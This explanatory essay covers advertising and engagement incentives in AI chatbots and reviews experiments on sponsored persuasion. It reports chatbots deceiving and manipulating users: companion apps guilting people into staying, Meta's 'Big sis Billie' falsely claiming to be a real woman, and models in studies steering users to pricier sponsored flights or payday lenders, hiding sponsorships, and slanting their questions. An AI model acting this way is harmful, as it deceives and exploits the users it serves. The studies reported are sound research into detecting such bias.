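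So optimising for approval and retention is enough to produce this behaviour, however a company makes its money. Withdrawing the update also shows that a company can act quickly when the harm is public and embarrassing. Milder flattery that users enjoy is less likely to cause a scandal, and it would still raise the ratings.

### Companions

Companies that make companion chatbots, which play a friend or lover, have an unusually direct interest in users becoming attached. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,200 conversations in popular companion apps in which the user said goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In an experiment, such tactics increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of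 curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Many of these apps make money from subscriptions and purchases, so here too the incentive to hold attention doesn't depend on advertising. One of the apps, which aimed to improve users' well-being, showed none of this behaviour, which suggests that designers can avoid it.

De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, but they measured this over short periods. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, people who chose to use it most also reported more loneliness and dependence on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely.

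Meta's case is more troubling. In August 2025 Horwitz reported on its internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages approved by Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist. According to the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and did not require them to give accurate information, even about cancer treatment. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children, which it said were mistakes and contrary to its policies.

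Horwitz also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried to catch a train there in the dark, fell, and died three days later. His daughter could understand a chatbot trying to get a user's attention to sell something, but not one inviting him to visit. Meta declined to comment on his death.

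These chatbots carried no advertisements, and Meta did not yet use conversations with them to target advertising. But current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two people said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had spent twenty years selling attention, and it plausibly carried its habits into a new product. Start-ups without that history also built flirtatious companions, however, so Meta's past probably does more to explain the scale of its chatbots than the idea of making them flirtatious.

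How an AI company earns its money should affect the length of conversations more than the amount of flattery. Suppose each answer costs half a cent to produce. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the company $15 after 1,000 answers, but only $10 after 2,000. If the company instead offers the service free and earns 1 cent per answer from advertisements, the same increase raises its profit from $5 to $10. A subscription company needs people to be pleased enough to renew, but it saves money when they get what they need and leave. An advertising company gains from every further question, including those a better first answer would have made unnecessary.

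That calculation fits OpenAI imperfectly. Most people who used ChatGPT before 2026 paid nothing, so OpenAI lost money on every answer it gave them. It still wanted many more such users, because a growing audience attracted investors and might later bring in revenue.

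## How do advertisements in chatbots work, and what have the companies promised?

OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users of ChatGPT in February 2026. In May 2024, Altman had told an audience at Harvard University that he thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that he also hated it "as an aesthetic choice".

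A year later he was more open to it. In an interview quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GPT 5 ad monetization and the superapp*, he suggested that OpenAI might take a cut when someone clicked on a product, as long as ChatGPT would have shown the product anyway and every seller paid the same rate. OpenAI would then have no temptation to favour whichever shop paid most, but with a percentage cut it would still earn more from expensive products.

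OpenAI then delayed advertising while it dealt with its competitors. On 2 December 2025 the company declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Reports that month also suggested that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content in their answers.

### Five principles

On 16 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products and had earlier run Facebook's main app, ruled that out. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), she set out five principles:

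- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI labels advertisements and keeps them separate from answers.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising, and there will always be a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid tier without them.
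- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Unlike Altman's remarks at Harvard, these are commitments that OpenAI can break, and some breaches would be much easier to detect than others. Anyone can check whether a paid tier without advertisements still exists. Researchers can roughly test answer independence by asking the same questions on accounts with and without advertisements. The promise about time spent is harder to check because only OpenAI knows what it trains its models to do and how it decides which version to release. The promise of mission alignment is so vague that almost any profitable advertisement would satisfy it.

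### From a conversation to a card

The test began on 9 February for adults in the United States who used the free tier or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system had come to work by October. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what to cook for a party of forty:

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents what a text is about, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
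2. The system searches an index for advertisements whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. It accepts approximate matches, since comparing the conversation with every advertisement would take too long. This search might find a grocery delivery service and a meal kit.
3. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. It might work out that a person cooking for forty would be interested in a caterer, even if they never used the word.
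4. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and the likelihood that the user will respond. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's budget, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction chooses the winner and sets the price. The language model has no say in this.
6. A last check drops anything inappropriate or too late to display. The advertisement then appears as a card below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

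OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". The guide does not give the formula, but these terms suggest that the auction works much like Google's, in which an advertisement that people are more likely to click can beat one with a higher bid.

Advertisers write a "context hint" describing the conversations in which their product might be useful. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) gives the limit as 280 characters. Advertisers cannot buy a keyword, as they can on Google, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the advertisement will appear in the conversations they describe.

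The advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the answers. Stellar Moments, summarising an interview with an OpenAI advertising executive named Awan, reports that ChatGPT has no information about which advertisement is on the screen unless the user presses a button to ask about it. This account is second-hand, but it fits the published design. If it is right, an advertiser's bid cannot directly change the answer shown above the advertisement.

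Advertising could also influence answers more slowly, in a way that separate code cannot prevent. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, and the answers from one happen to lead people to click on more advertisements. If managers consider that income when they choose between versions, ChatGPT's answers will gradually become better for advertising, even though the advertising system never alters them. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it would break the promise to optimise answers for helpfulness. But users have to rely on that promise here, whereas separate code gives them some protection even if engineers are careless.

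### What advertisers learn

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system can personalise advertisements using the current conversation, past chats, responses to earlier advertisements and ChatGPT's memory (details it has kept about the user). Users can turn off this personalisation and delete their advertising data. When the test launched, people on the free tier could also opt out of all advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day.

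The combination of a person's current conversation and past behaviour is attractive to advertisers. Search advertising relies mostly on what someone wants at the moment, while advertising on social networks relies mostly on what kind of person they are. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can use both, by taking the general subject from the conversation and then using the person's past behaviour to rank the possible advertisements.

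Advertisers do not see users' chats, memories or personal details. They receive totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement, clicked on it and later bought something. OpenAI counts purchases with a "pixel", a piece of code that an advertiser adds to its website, and a similar tool that reports sales from the advertiser's servers. In May, OpenAI introduced these tools to more advertisers (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Its promise to keep conversations private covers what it gives to advertisers, but these tools send information from advertisers to OpenAI, so OpenAI can learn what people do after they leave ChatGPT.

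Advertisers can also learn about a user's conversation from a click. OpenAI lets them put a fixed tracking label on the link in each advertisement. A training company could write one advertisement for people who want to leave their jobs and give that link its own label. Anyone who arrived through it would probably have been talking to ChatGPT about leaving their job. If they then entered their name on the company's site, the company could connect their name to that topic, even though OpenAI had not shared any of the conversation. OpenAI has promised to prevent very narrow targeting, which should reduce this problem, but the right limit is hard to set because advertisers pay more for precise targeting.

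### Two dollars and fifty cents

The annualised run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business passed $100 million in the spring, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion on 31 August. In early December, Friar said it had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

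The last figure probably makes the business look stronger than it is, because shops advertise heavily at that time of year. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its overall figure. If Friar had annualized a single day's sales, ChatGPT would have needed to earn only about $8.2 million that day.

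Sources also disagree on how many countries have the advertising. EconoTimes gives 89 for October, while other reports give 83. EconoTimes's December article dates the 89 countries to August, but OpenAI gave the number as "over 40" on 31 August, so October is more likely. OpenAI was then opening its self-service system to advertisers across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

Google took about four years from the launch of AdWords to reach annual revenue of $3.2 billion. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, says that OpenAI's story isn't the same as Google's, although the company is clearly hoping for a sequel. One difference is that OpenAI had a huge audience before it sold a single advertisement. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts that audience at 1.2 billion people a week, which gives:

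$$\frac{\$3\ \text{billion a year}}{1.2\ \text{billion weekly users}} = \$2.50\ \text{per user a year}.$$

Meta earned about $55 from each of its daily users in 2025, 22 times OpenAI's figure of about $2.50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because people who use an app every day see more advertisements than people who open it once a week. OpenAI's total also includes subscribers to the more expensive tiers, teenagers, and people in countries where it shows no advertisements. But even if only half of its users could see advertisements, OpenAI would be earning $5 from each of them, less than a tenth of Meta's figure.

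ChatGPT's advertising is currently light. OpenAI advises new advertisers to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. If every advertiser paid $4 a click, yearly ad revenue of $2.50 per user would amount to five clicks a year for every eight users.

OpenAI has strong reasons to want more advertising revenue. Forlini reports that the company expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and that its annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below its own targets. Advertising supplied about 6% of that revenue. OpenAI already has 1.2 billion users, so most of any large increase has to come from showing each person more advertisements or charging more for each one. If it doubled the number of advertisements and slightly more than doubled the price, it would earn $11 per user a year, a fifth of Meta's figure. The total would be about $13 billion a year,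 less than a third of the cash it expected to burn in 2026.

OpenAI has already started doing both. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports a test of advertisements shown while ChatGPT processes a prompt, and OpenAI's examples show them while it generates an image. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had brought in two advertising firms to help sell the empty places. Those places were empty either because OpenAI preferred no advertisement to an irrelevant one or because it didn't have enough advertisers. The first reason would be a good sign only if OpenAI still leaves places empty when it has more buyers.

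To make each advertisement more valuable, OpenAI has added "custom audiences", which let advertisers target chosen groups, such as existing customers. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also rewrite an advertisement's headline or translate its text to make it more relevant.

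The biggest change may be "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI announced as a test in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chats, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). Until then OpenAI had sold only placement, but a sponsored chatbot can also try to persuade the user by arguing for the product and answering objections.

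None of this breaks the January principles. Simo had described cards below answers as the first format to test, and said that people might soon be able to ask questions about an advertisement. Still, in less than a year OpenAI has gone from one card under an answer to several formats and much more precise ad-buying tools.

### Why Zoë Hitzig resigned

Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the test began and explained why in The New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and wrote that AI is expensive to run and advertisements can be an important way to pay for it. She objected to OpenAI building its advertising on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. They had shared these things partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden motive.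 She argued that no earlier company had a record of private disclosure like it, and that nobody understood well enough how an advertiser might use it to manipulate people.

She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles but worried that later ones might not, because a growing advertising business would give the company more and more reason to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies.

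Facebook's promise to let users vote was weaker than it looked. In December 2012 the company asked users whether it should abolish the voting system. Nearly 670,000 people took part, and about 88% of them voted against the proposed changes. But the result was binding only if about 300 million people, or 30% of users, voted, so Facebook abolished the system anyway.

Hitzig's point about disclosure is hard to answer. Someone who spends an hour describing their marriage to a chatbot reveals more than someone who searches for "divorce lawyer". Users who described their marriages in 2024, when Altman was still calling advertising a last resort, could not have taken it into account. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, but that rule does not limit which old conversations may help to choose an advertisement. Users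 can tell the system not to use their past chats if they know about the setting.

Her prediction about incentives is less certain. Academics at the University of Sydney also asked in January, in *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Awan replies that all of OpenAI's products depend on trust and that advertising will never be its only source of income. This is a serious reply, because advertising makes up about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 98% of Meta's. A scandal over biased answers could cost OpenAI far more in lost subscriptions and business contracts than it earns from advertisements.

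But those other customers don't see the advertisements. Advertising is the main way to earn money from people who never subscribe, and the managers responsible for the free tier will feel the pressure Hitzig describes. A company can treat its business customers carefully while gradually making the free product worse. Having several sources of income probably protects OpenAI's answers better than it protects free users from more advertisements or closer targeting.

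### OpenAI's case for free access

Friar defended the advertisements at Davos in January, saying in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) that OpenAI's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Most people will never spend $20 a month on a chatbot, and if good AI becomes as useful as its makers expect, being unable to afford it will be a real disadvantage. If an answer costs half a cent to produce, the present advertising revenue of $2.50 per user a year pays for 500 answers, or about ten a week.

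This case has two weaknesses. First, people on the Go tier pay $8 a month and still see advertisements, so advertising is also a way to earn more from paying users. Second, OpenAI would probably have kept a free tier even if it had not introduced advertisements, though perhaps a more limited one. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* argues that AI companies are unlikely to abandon free use because it attracts people who may subscribe later. A fair comparison is therefore between a generous free service with advertisements and a more limited one without them. Many users would choose the generous one, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting free users in its test choose.

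OpenAI also says the advertisements have not damaged trust. In March, about six weeks into the test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said people rarely dismissed the advertisements. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It did not publish the numbers or explain in either announcement how it measured trust. People may rarely dismiss the advertisements because they like them, or because they ignore them, as most people do with banners on websites.

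Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether people were right to trust ChatGPT. If a company started to bias its answers and users didn't notice, their trust would stay as high as before. Experiments with sponsored answers suggest that people often don't notice.

### What the other companies do

OpenAI's rivals have chosen different policies, some of which they announced long enough ago that they may have changed since:

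| Company | Policy on advertising and AI | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cards and other labelled formats in ChatGPT for adults on the free and Go tiers; a promise that they don't affect answers | Late 2026 |
| Google | Advertisements beside AI-written search answers and in AI Mode, its conversational search | August 2026 |
| Google's Gemini app | No advertisements and no immediate plans for them | January 2026 |
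| Microsoft | Advertisements in its Copilot assistant | August 2026 |
| Meta | Conversations with its assistant help to choose advertisements on its other apps | December 2025 |
| Perplexity | Tried advertisements and dropped them | August 2026 |
| xAI | Plans to sell places in the answers of its chatbot, Grok | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | No advertisements in Claude, and no answers influenced by advertisers | February 2026 |

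Google and Microsoft had the easiest start because they already had advertisers. According to *LLM Ads Explained*, both show advertisements in their AI products from campaigns that businesses are already running. Microsoft began in 2023 with the chatbot in its Bing search engine, and attracted little of the criticism that OpenAI met three years later. People may mind advertisements less in something that looks like a search engine, or they may have told Bing less about themselves.

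A chatbot without advertisements can still serve an advertising business, as Meta's does. Someone who talks to Meta's assistant about hiking may later see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Announcing the change in October 2025, Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics or sexual orientation in this way, but it gave users of the assistant no way to opt out. OpenAI treats its users better on this point, because they can switch off the use of their past chats. Meta had an older advertising business and more valuable profiles than OpenAI, so it could profit from conversations without showing advertisements in them.

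Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but later dropped them, because its executives worried that users would stop believing its answers. Dropping them cost the company little, since advertising had brought in very little and it had subscriptions to sell. Musk, by contrast, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay for a place in Grok's suggestions. He said the ideal moment to advertise a solution was when a user was trying to solve a problem. Simo ruled out this arrangement for ChatGPT five months later.

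Anthropic made its promise a few days before OpenAI's test began, and then advertised it during the Super Bowl. Its commercials showed people asking for personal advice and getting a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised never to run advertisements like that. He also complained that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. He was right that the commercials did not show OpenAI's policy, but a chatbot company could do what they showed, and Musk had come fairly close to proposing it.

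Anthropic's promise is useful as marketing, and it costs the company little while businesses and programmers supply most of its revenue. The promise may still be sincere, but it hasn't been tested. Anthropic also left room to reconsider, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to. OpenAI more firmly promised that it would "always" offer an ad-free tier and "never" sell data, although it, unlike Anthropic, has advertisers to please.

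## Can a sponsor change what a chatbot tells people, and do they notice?

OpenAI sells advertisers a place below ChatGPT's answers and promises that they can't buy influence over the answers. This is placement, which gives a product a better position without changing its description. In persuasion, the model's answers promote the sponsored product. Most experiments on sponsored chatbots have tested persuasion by instructing a model to favour a sponsor. They can show how well this would work and whether people would notice, but not whether any company is doing it.

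### Choosing an eBook

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared placement and persuasion directly. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored.

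The search page listed sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot also listed them first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions were instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was instructed to hide what it was doing.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
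|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with a label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With placement in the chat, people picked one slightly more often than that, but the advantage over placement in search was small enough to be chance. Persuasion had a much larger effect, changing the choice of about one person in three compared with placement in the same chat. The five models did not differ significantly.

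The label and warning made surprisingly little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a fall of about 12 points, which would be a useful reduction. The two groups took part a few weeks apart, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between placement and persuasion.

Salvi and colleagues asked people whether the system seemed biased and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported any bias, but when they named books, they were right about 80% of the time. So most people failed to detect the sponsorship because they never suspected bias. The score for the labelled version may understate what people knew, since someone could see a "Sponsored" label and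 still think the chatbot's advice was fair.

The models could usually promote sponsored books without lying, so an auditor who only checked facts would have missed nearly all of the promotion. They praised sponsored books in nearly every description and wrote about 67 more words on them than on other books. They also raised doubts about competing books or described them flatly, and conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. Praise showed no such link, but it was so common that the experiment could hardly have detected one.

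After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference among the five groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. They didn't care much which book they got, and it may be harder to change someone's mind about a car or a pension.

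The result suggests that persuasion did these people little harm. That is to be expected, since software picked the sponsored books at random and they were on average as good as the rest. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. Some people evidently resented the persuasion once they knew about it.

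### A flight at twice the price

Real advertisers are not a random selection, and some sell things that are worse or more expensive than the alternatives. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases on 23 models with simulated customers. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much. The website's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to.

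Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They described the chance of a sponsored recommendation with this formula:

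$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right).$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\beta$ measures the model's response to the customer's costs, $\gamma$ its response to the website's income, and $\alpha$ its tendency to recommend sponsors regardless of both.

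Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other costs $600. The extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. The website would earn $13 from the sponsored flight at a 1% commission and $260 at 20%. Most of the models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. In a later test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model mostly followed the instruction to favour sponsors unless the customer obviously couldn't afford the flight.

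In another test, the customer had already named the airline they wanted. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in more than 80% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, but the models often didn't mention the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus had been among the least willing to recommend a sponsor, but when it brought up the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

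In the most worrying test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could easily have decided that promoting them was never necessary. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always decided this, but each of the other nine models in this test promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time.

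*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that Wu and colleagues showed only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, since some people would pay more for a better airline. The second objection has some force for flights but hardly any for payday loans. The first is right in that the experiment doesn't show ChatGPT or any other chatbot steering its users. But the instructions left the decision to the models, and the models differed widely in what they did, which suggests that developers can train a model to put the customer first.

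### A thirty-token defence

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. These rates fell to 1% and zero when the customer's message included a short request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

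This is less impressive than it sounds, because the request told the model to choose by price. But another request, which only told the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines, reduced the rates to about 4% and 1.5%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser had less effect, leaving them at 20% and 16.5%. Instructions from the website also had less effect. When the website told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, the rate fell from 45% to 26%.

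People who suspect a chatbot of favouring a sponsor can therefore protect themselves easily, at least when they can compare products on price. But most people in the eBook experiment suspected nothing, so they would have had no reason to ask.

The request may not help with harmful products either, though Maier and colleagues tested it only on flights. Without the request, the downloadable models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. Their software counted any mention of a payday loan as a promotion, including a warning against one. They read 30 replies and estimated that the resulting error was below 2%. That sample is too small to establish the estimate, but the rate would still be very high with an error of 10%.

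Maier and colleagues also found a weakness in most of these tests, which use another AI model to decide what each reply recommended. When three models judged the same 1,000 replies about flights, the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 47%, 65% or 71%. The large effects in these experiments are probably real, but the exact percentages depend on which model judges the replies.

### Advertisements that read like advice

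Wu and Maier both used simulated customers, so neither could learn how sponsored answers felt to people. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised adverts into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The chatbot inferred each person's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, chose a product and mentioned it where it seemed to fit. Someone who wanted general travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because a Japanese travel company had paid for it.

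Each participant saw chatbot answers with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. About half of those shown labelled advertisements did not notice any. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have concluded that hidden advertisements improved its chatbot. OpenAI's measures of trust in ChatGPT may have the same weakness, although its labelled cards are much easier to recognise than Tang's advertisements. Few of Tang's participants clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. Requiring chatbots to answer such questions truthfully would probably help.

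### Whom a shopping agent serves

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for products on someone's behalf and may also buy them. It could work for the shopper, a shop or a platform that sells advertising, and shoppers may not know which. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied which party an agent was supposed to represent, and reported that assigning these roles induced sponsorship bias in recommenders built on large language models.

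Wu and colleagues found that such instructions don't always work as intended. They told models to act only for the customer, only for the booking company, or for both equally. Many models moved in the expected direction, but few followed the instructions fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under nearly all of these instructions, in many cases more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it less often whichever party it was told to serve. A company could therefore tell its agent to put shoppers first and wrongly believe that it does.

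Agents may also change which kind of advertising works. In 7,000 simulated shopping sessions, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents looked at more products than human shoppers do and paid less attention to a product's rank in the list. A high rank would be worth less to advertisers, so they would have more reason to influence what the agent reads about the product. They can do this without paying the chatbot's developer. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested 19 techniques that writers of product comparisons use to influence people, and the techniques shifted the rankings of all seven models.

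Some advertisements already go directly to AI agents through the outside tools they use to look things up. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 6,499 of these advertisements and found that 42% carried none of the five pieces of disclosure information it checked for. An agent could pass on such an advertisement as ordinary information even if nobody had told it to favour a sponsor.

A sponsor could even influence the questions an agent asks. Suppose one pair of headphones has excellent sound, another is very comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. If the maker of the comfortable pair sponsors the agent, the agent could ask, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares most about sound, then comfort, will truthfully answer "comfort", and the agent will recommend the comfortable pair, even though the other pair suits the shopper better.

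Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used simulated shoppers to test whether a chatbot's recommendations could be steered toward a sponsor. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from a sale changed none of the 40 recommendations. But when Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and not the rival's, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It detected the problem only when it also assessed whether the question had covered the important choice. Li's shoppers and products were very simple, so the size of the effect means little, but the experiment shows how a sponsor could influence a recommendation that looks fair.

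### What real chatbots do

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent audit of product advice from real chatbots, though it didn't test advertising. In September 2026, the researchers took 117 shopping questions that people had really asked chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI-written search summaries, and to the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers use. They got 1,536 responses.

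When ChatGPT recommended products, it phrased its recommendation as a personal preference, such as "my pick would be", 79% of the time. Gemini did so 7% of the time and Google's summaries 2%. ChatGPT's picks also changed when someone asked the same question twice. On average, only about 18% of all the products in the two answers appeared in both, although this is an underestimate because ChatGPT sometimes used different names for the same product.

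None of this shows commercial bias. The researchers weren't logged in, and ChatGPT shows advertisements to people who are. But a phone company would benefit from influencing a chatbot that talks like a friend with a favourite phone. The instability of the answers would also make bias hard to notice, because a customer who got a sponsored answer might get a different one an hour later.

Emma Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 real advertisements from ChatGPT using 91 simulated accounts with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This kind of audit can show who gets which advertisement, but not what the chatbot would have answered without one.

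Two marketing firms have studied the question more directly. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* examined about 50,000 searches and found that in 96% of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* reports that the advertising firm Floodlight ran 550 queries and found that ChatGPT almost never recommended the advertised brand.

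These results show that buying ads doesn't usually get a company into the answer. There could still be a small bias towards advertisers, because neither firm knew how often the same companies would have appeared if they hadn't advertised. If ChatGPT would have cited them in 4% of answers anyway, advertising made no difference, but if it would have cited them in only 1%, advertising made them about four times as likely to appear.

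OpenAI says that ChatGPT keeps advertisements in a separate system and shows them below the answer. This is much closer to placement than to the persuasion in these experiments, and milder than the placement in the eBook chat, where the sponsored books were unlabelled and came first among the chatbot's suggestions. If OpenAI does what it says, the 26.8% in the eBook experiment is a better guide to ChatGPT's influence than the 61.2%. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes Microsoft's advertisements in Copilot as separate from its answers too. Google's search summaries, however, can carry advertisements inside the summary in some countries.

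Placement and persuasion can be hard to tell apart. According to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), Copilot writes a sentence above its sponsored box that connects the advertisement to the user's question. Depending on its wording, that sentence could be a neutral introduction or the start of a sales pitch. The sponsored chatbots that OpenAI began testing in September are openly a form of persuasion, and the eBook experiment suggests that their label will do little to reduce their influence if they argue well.

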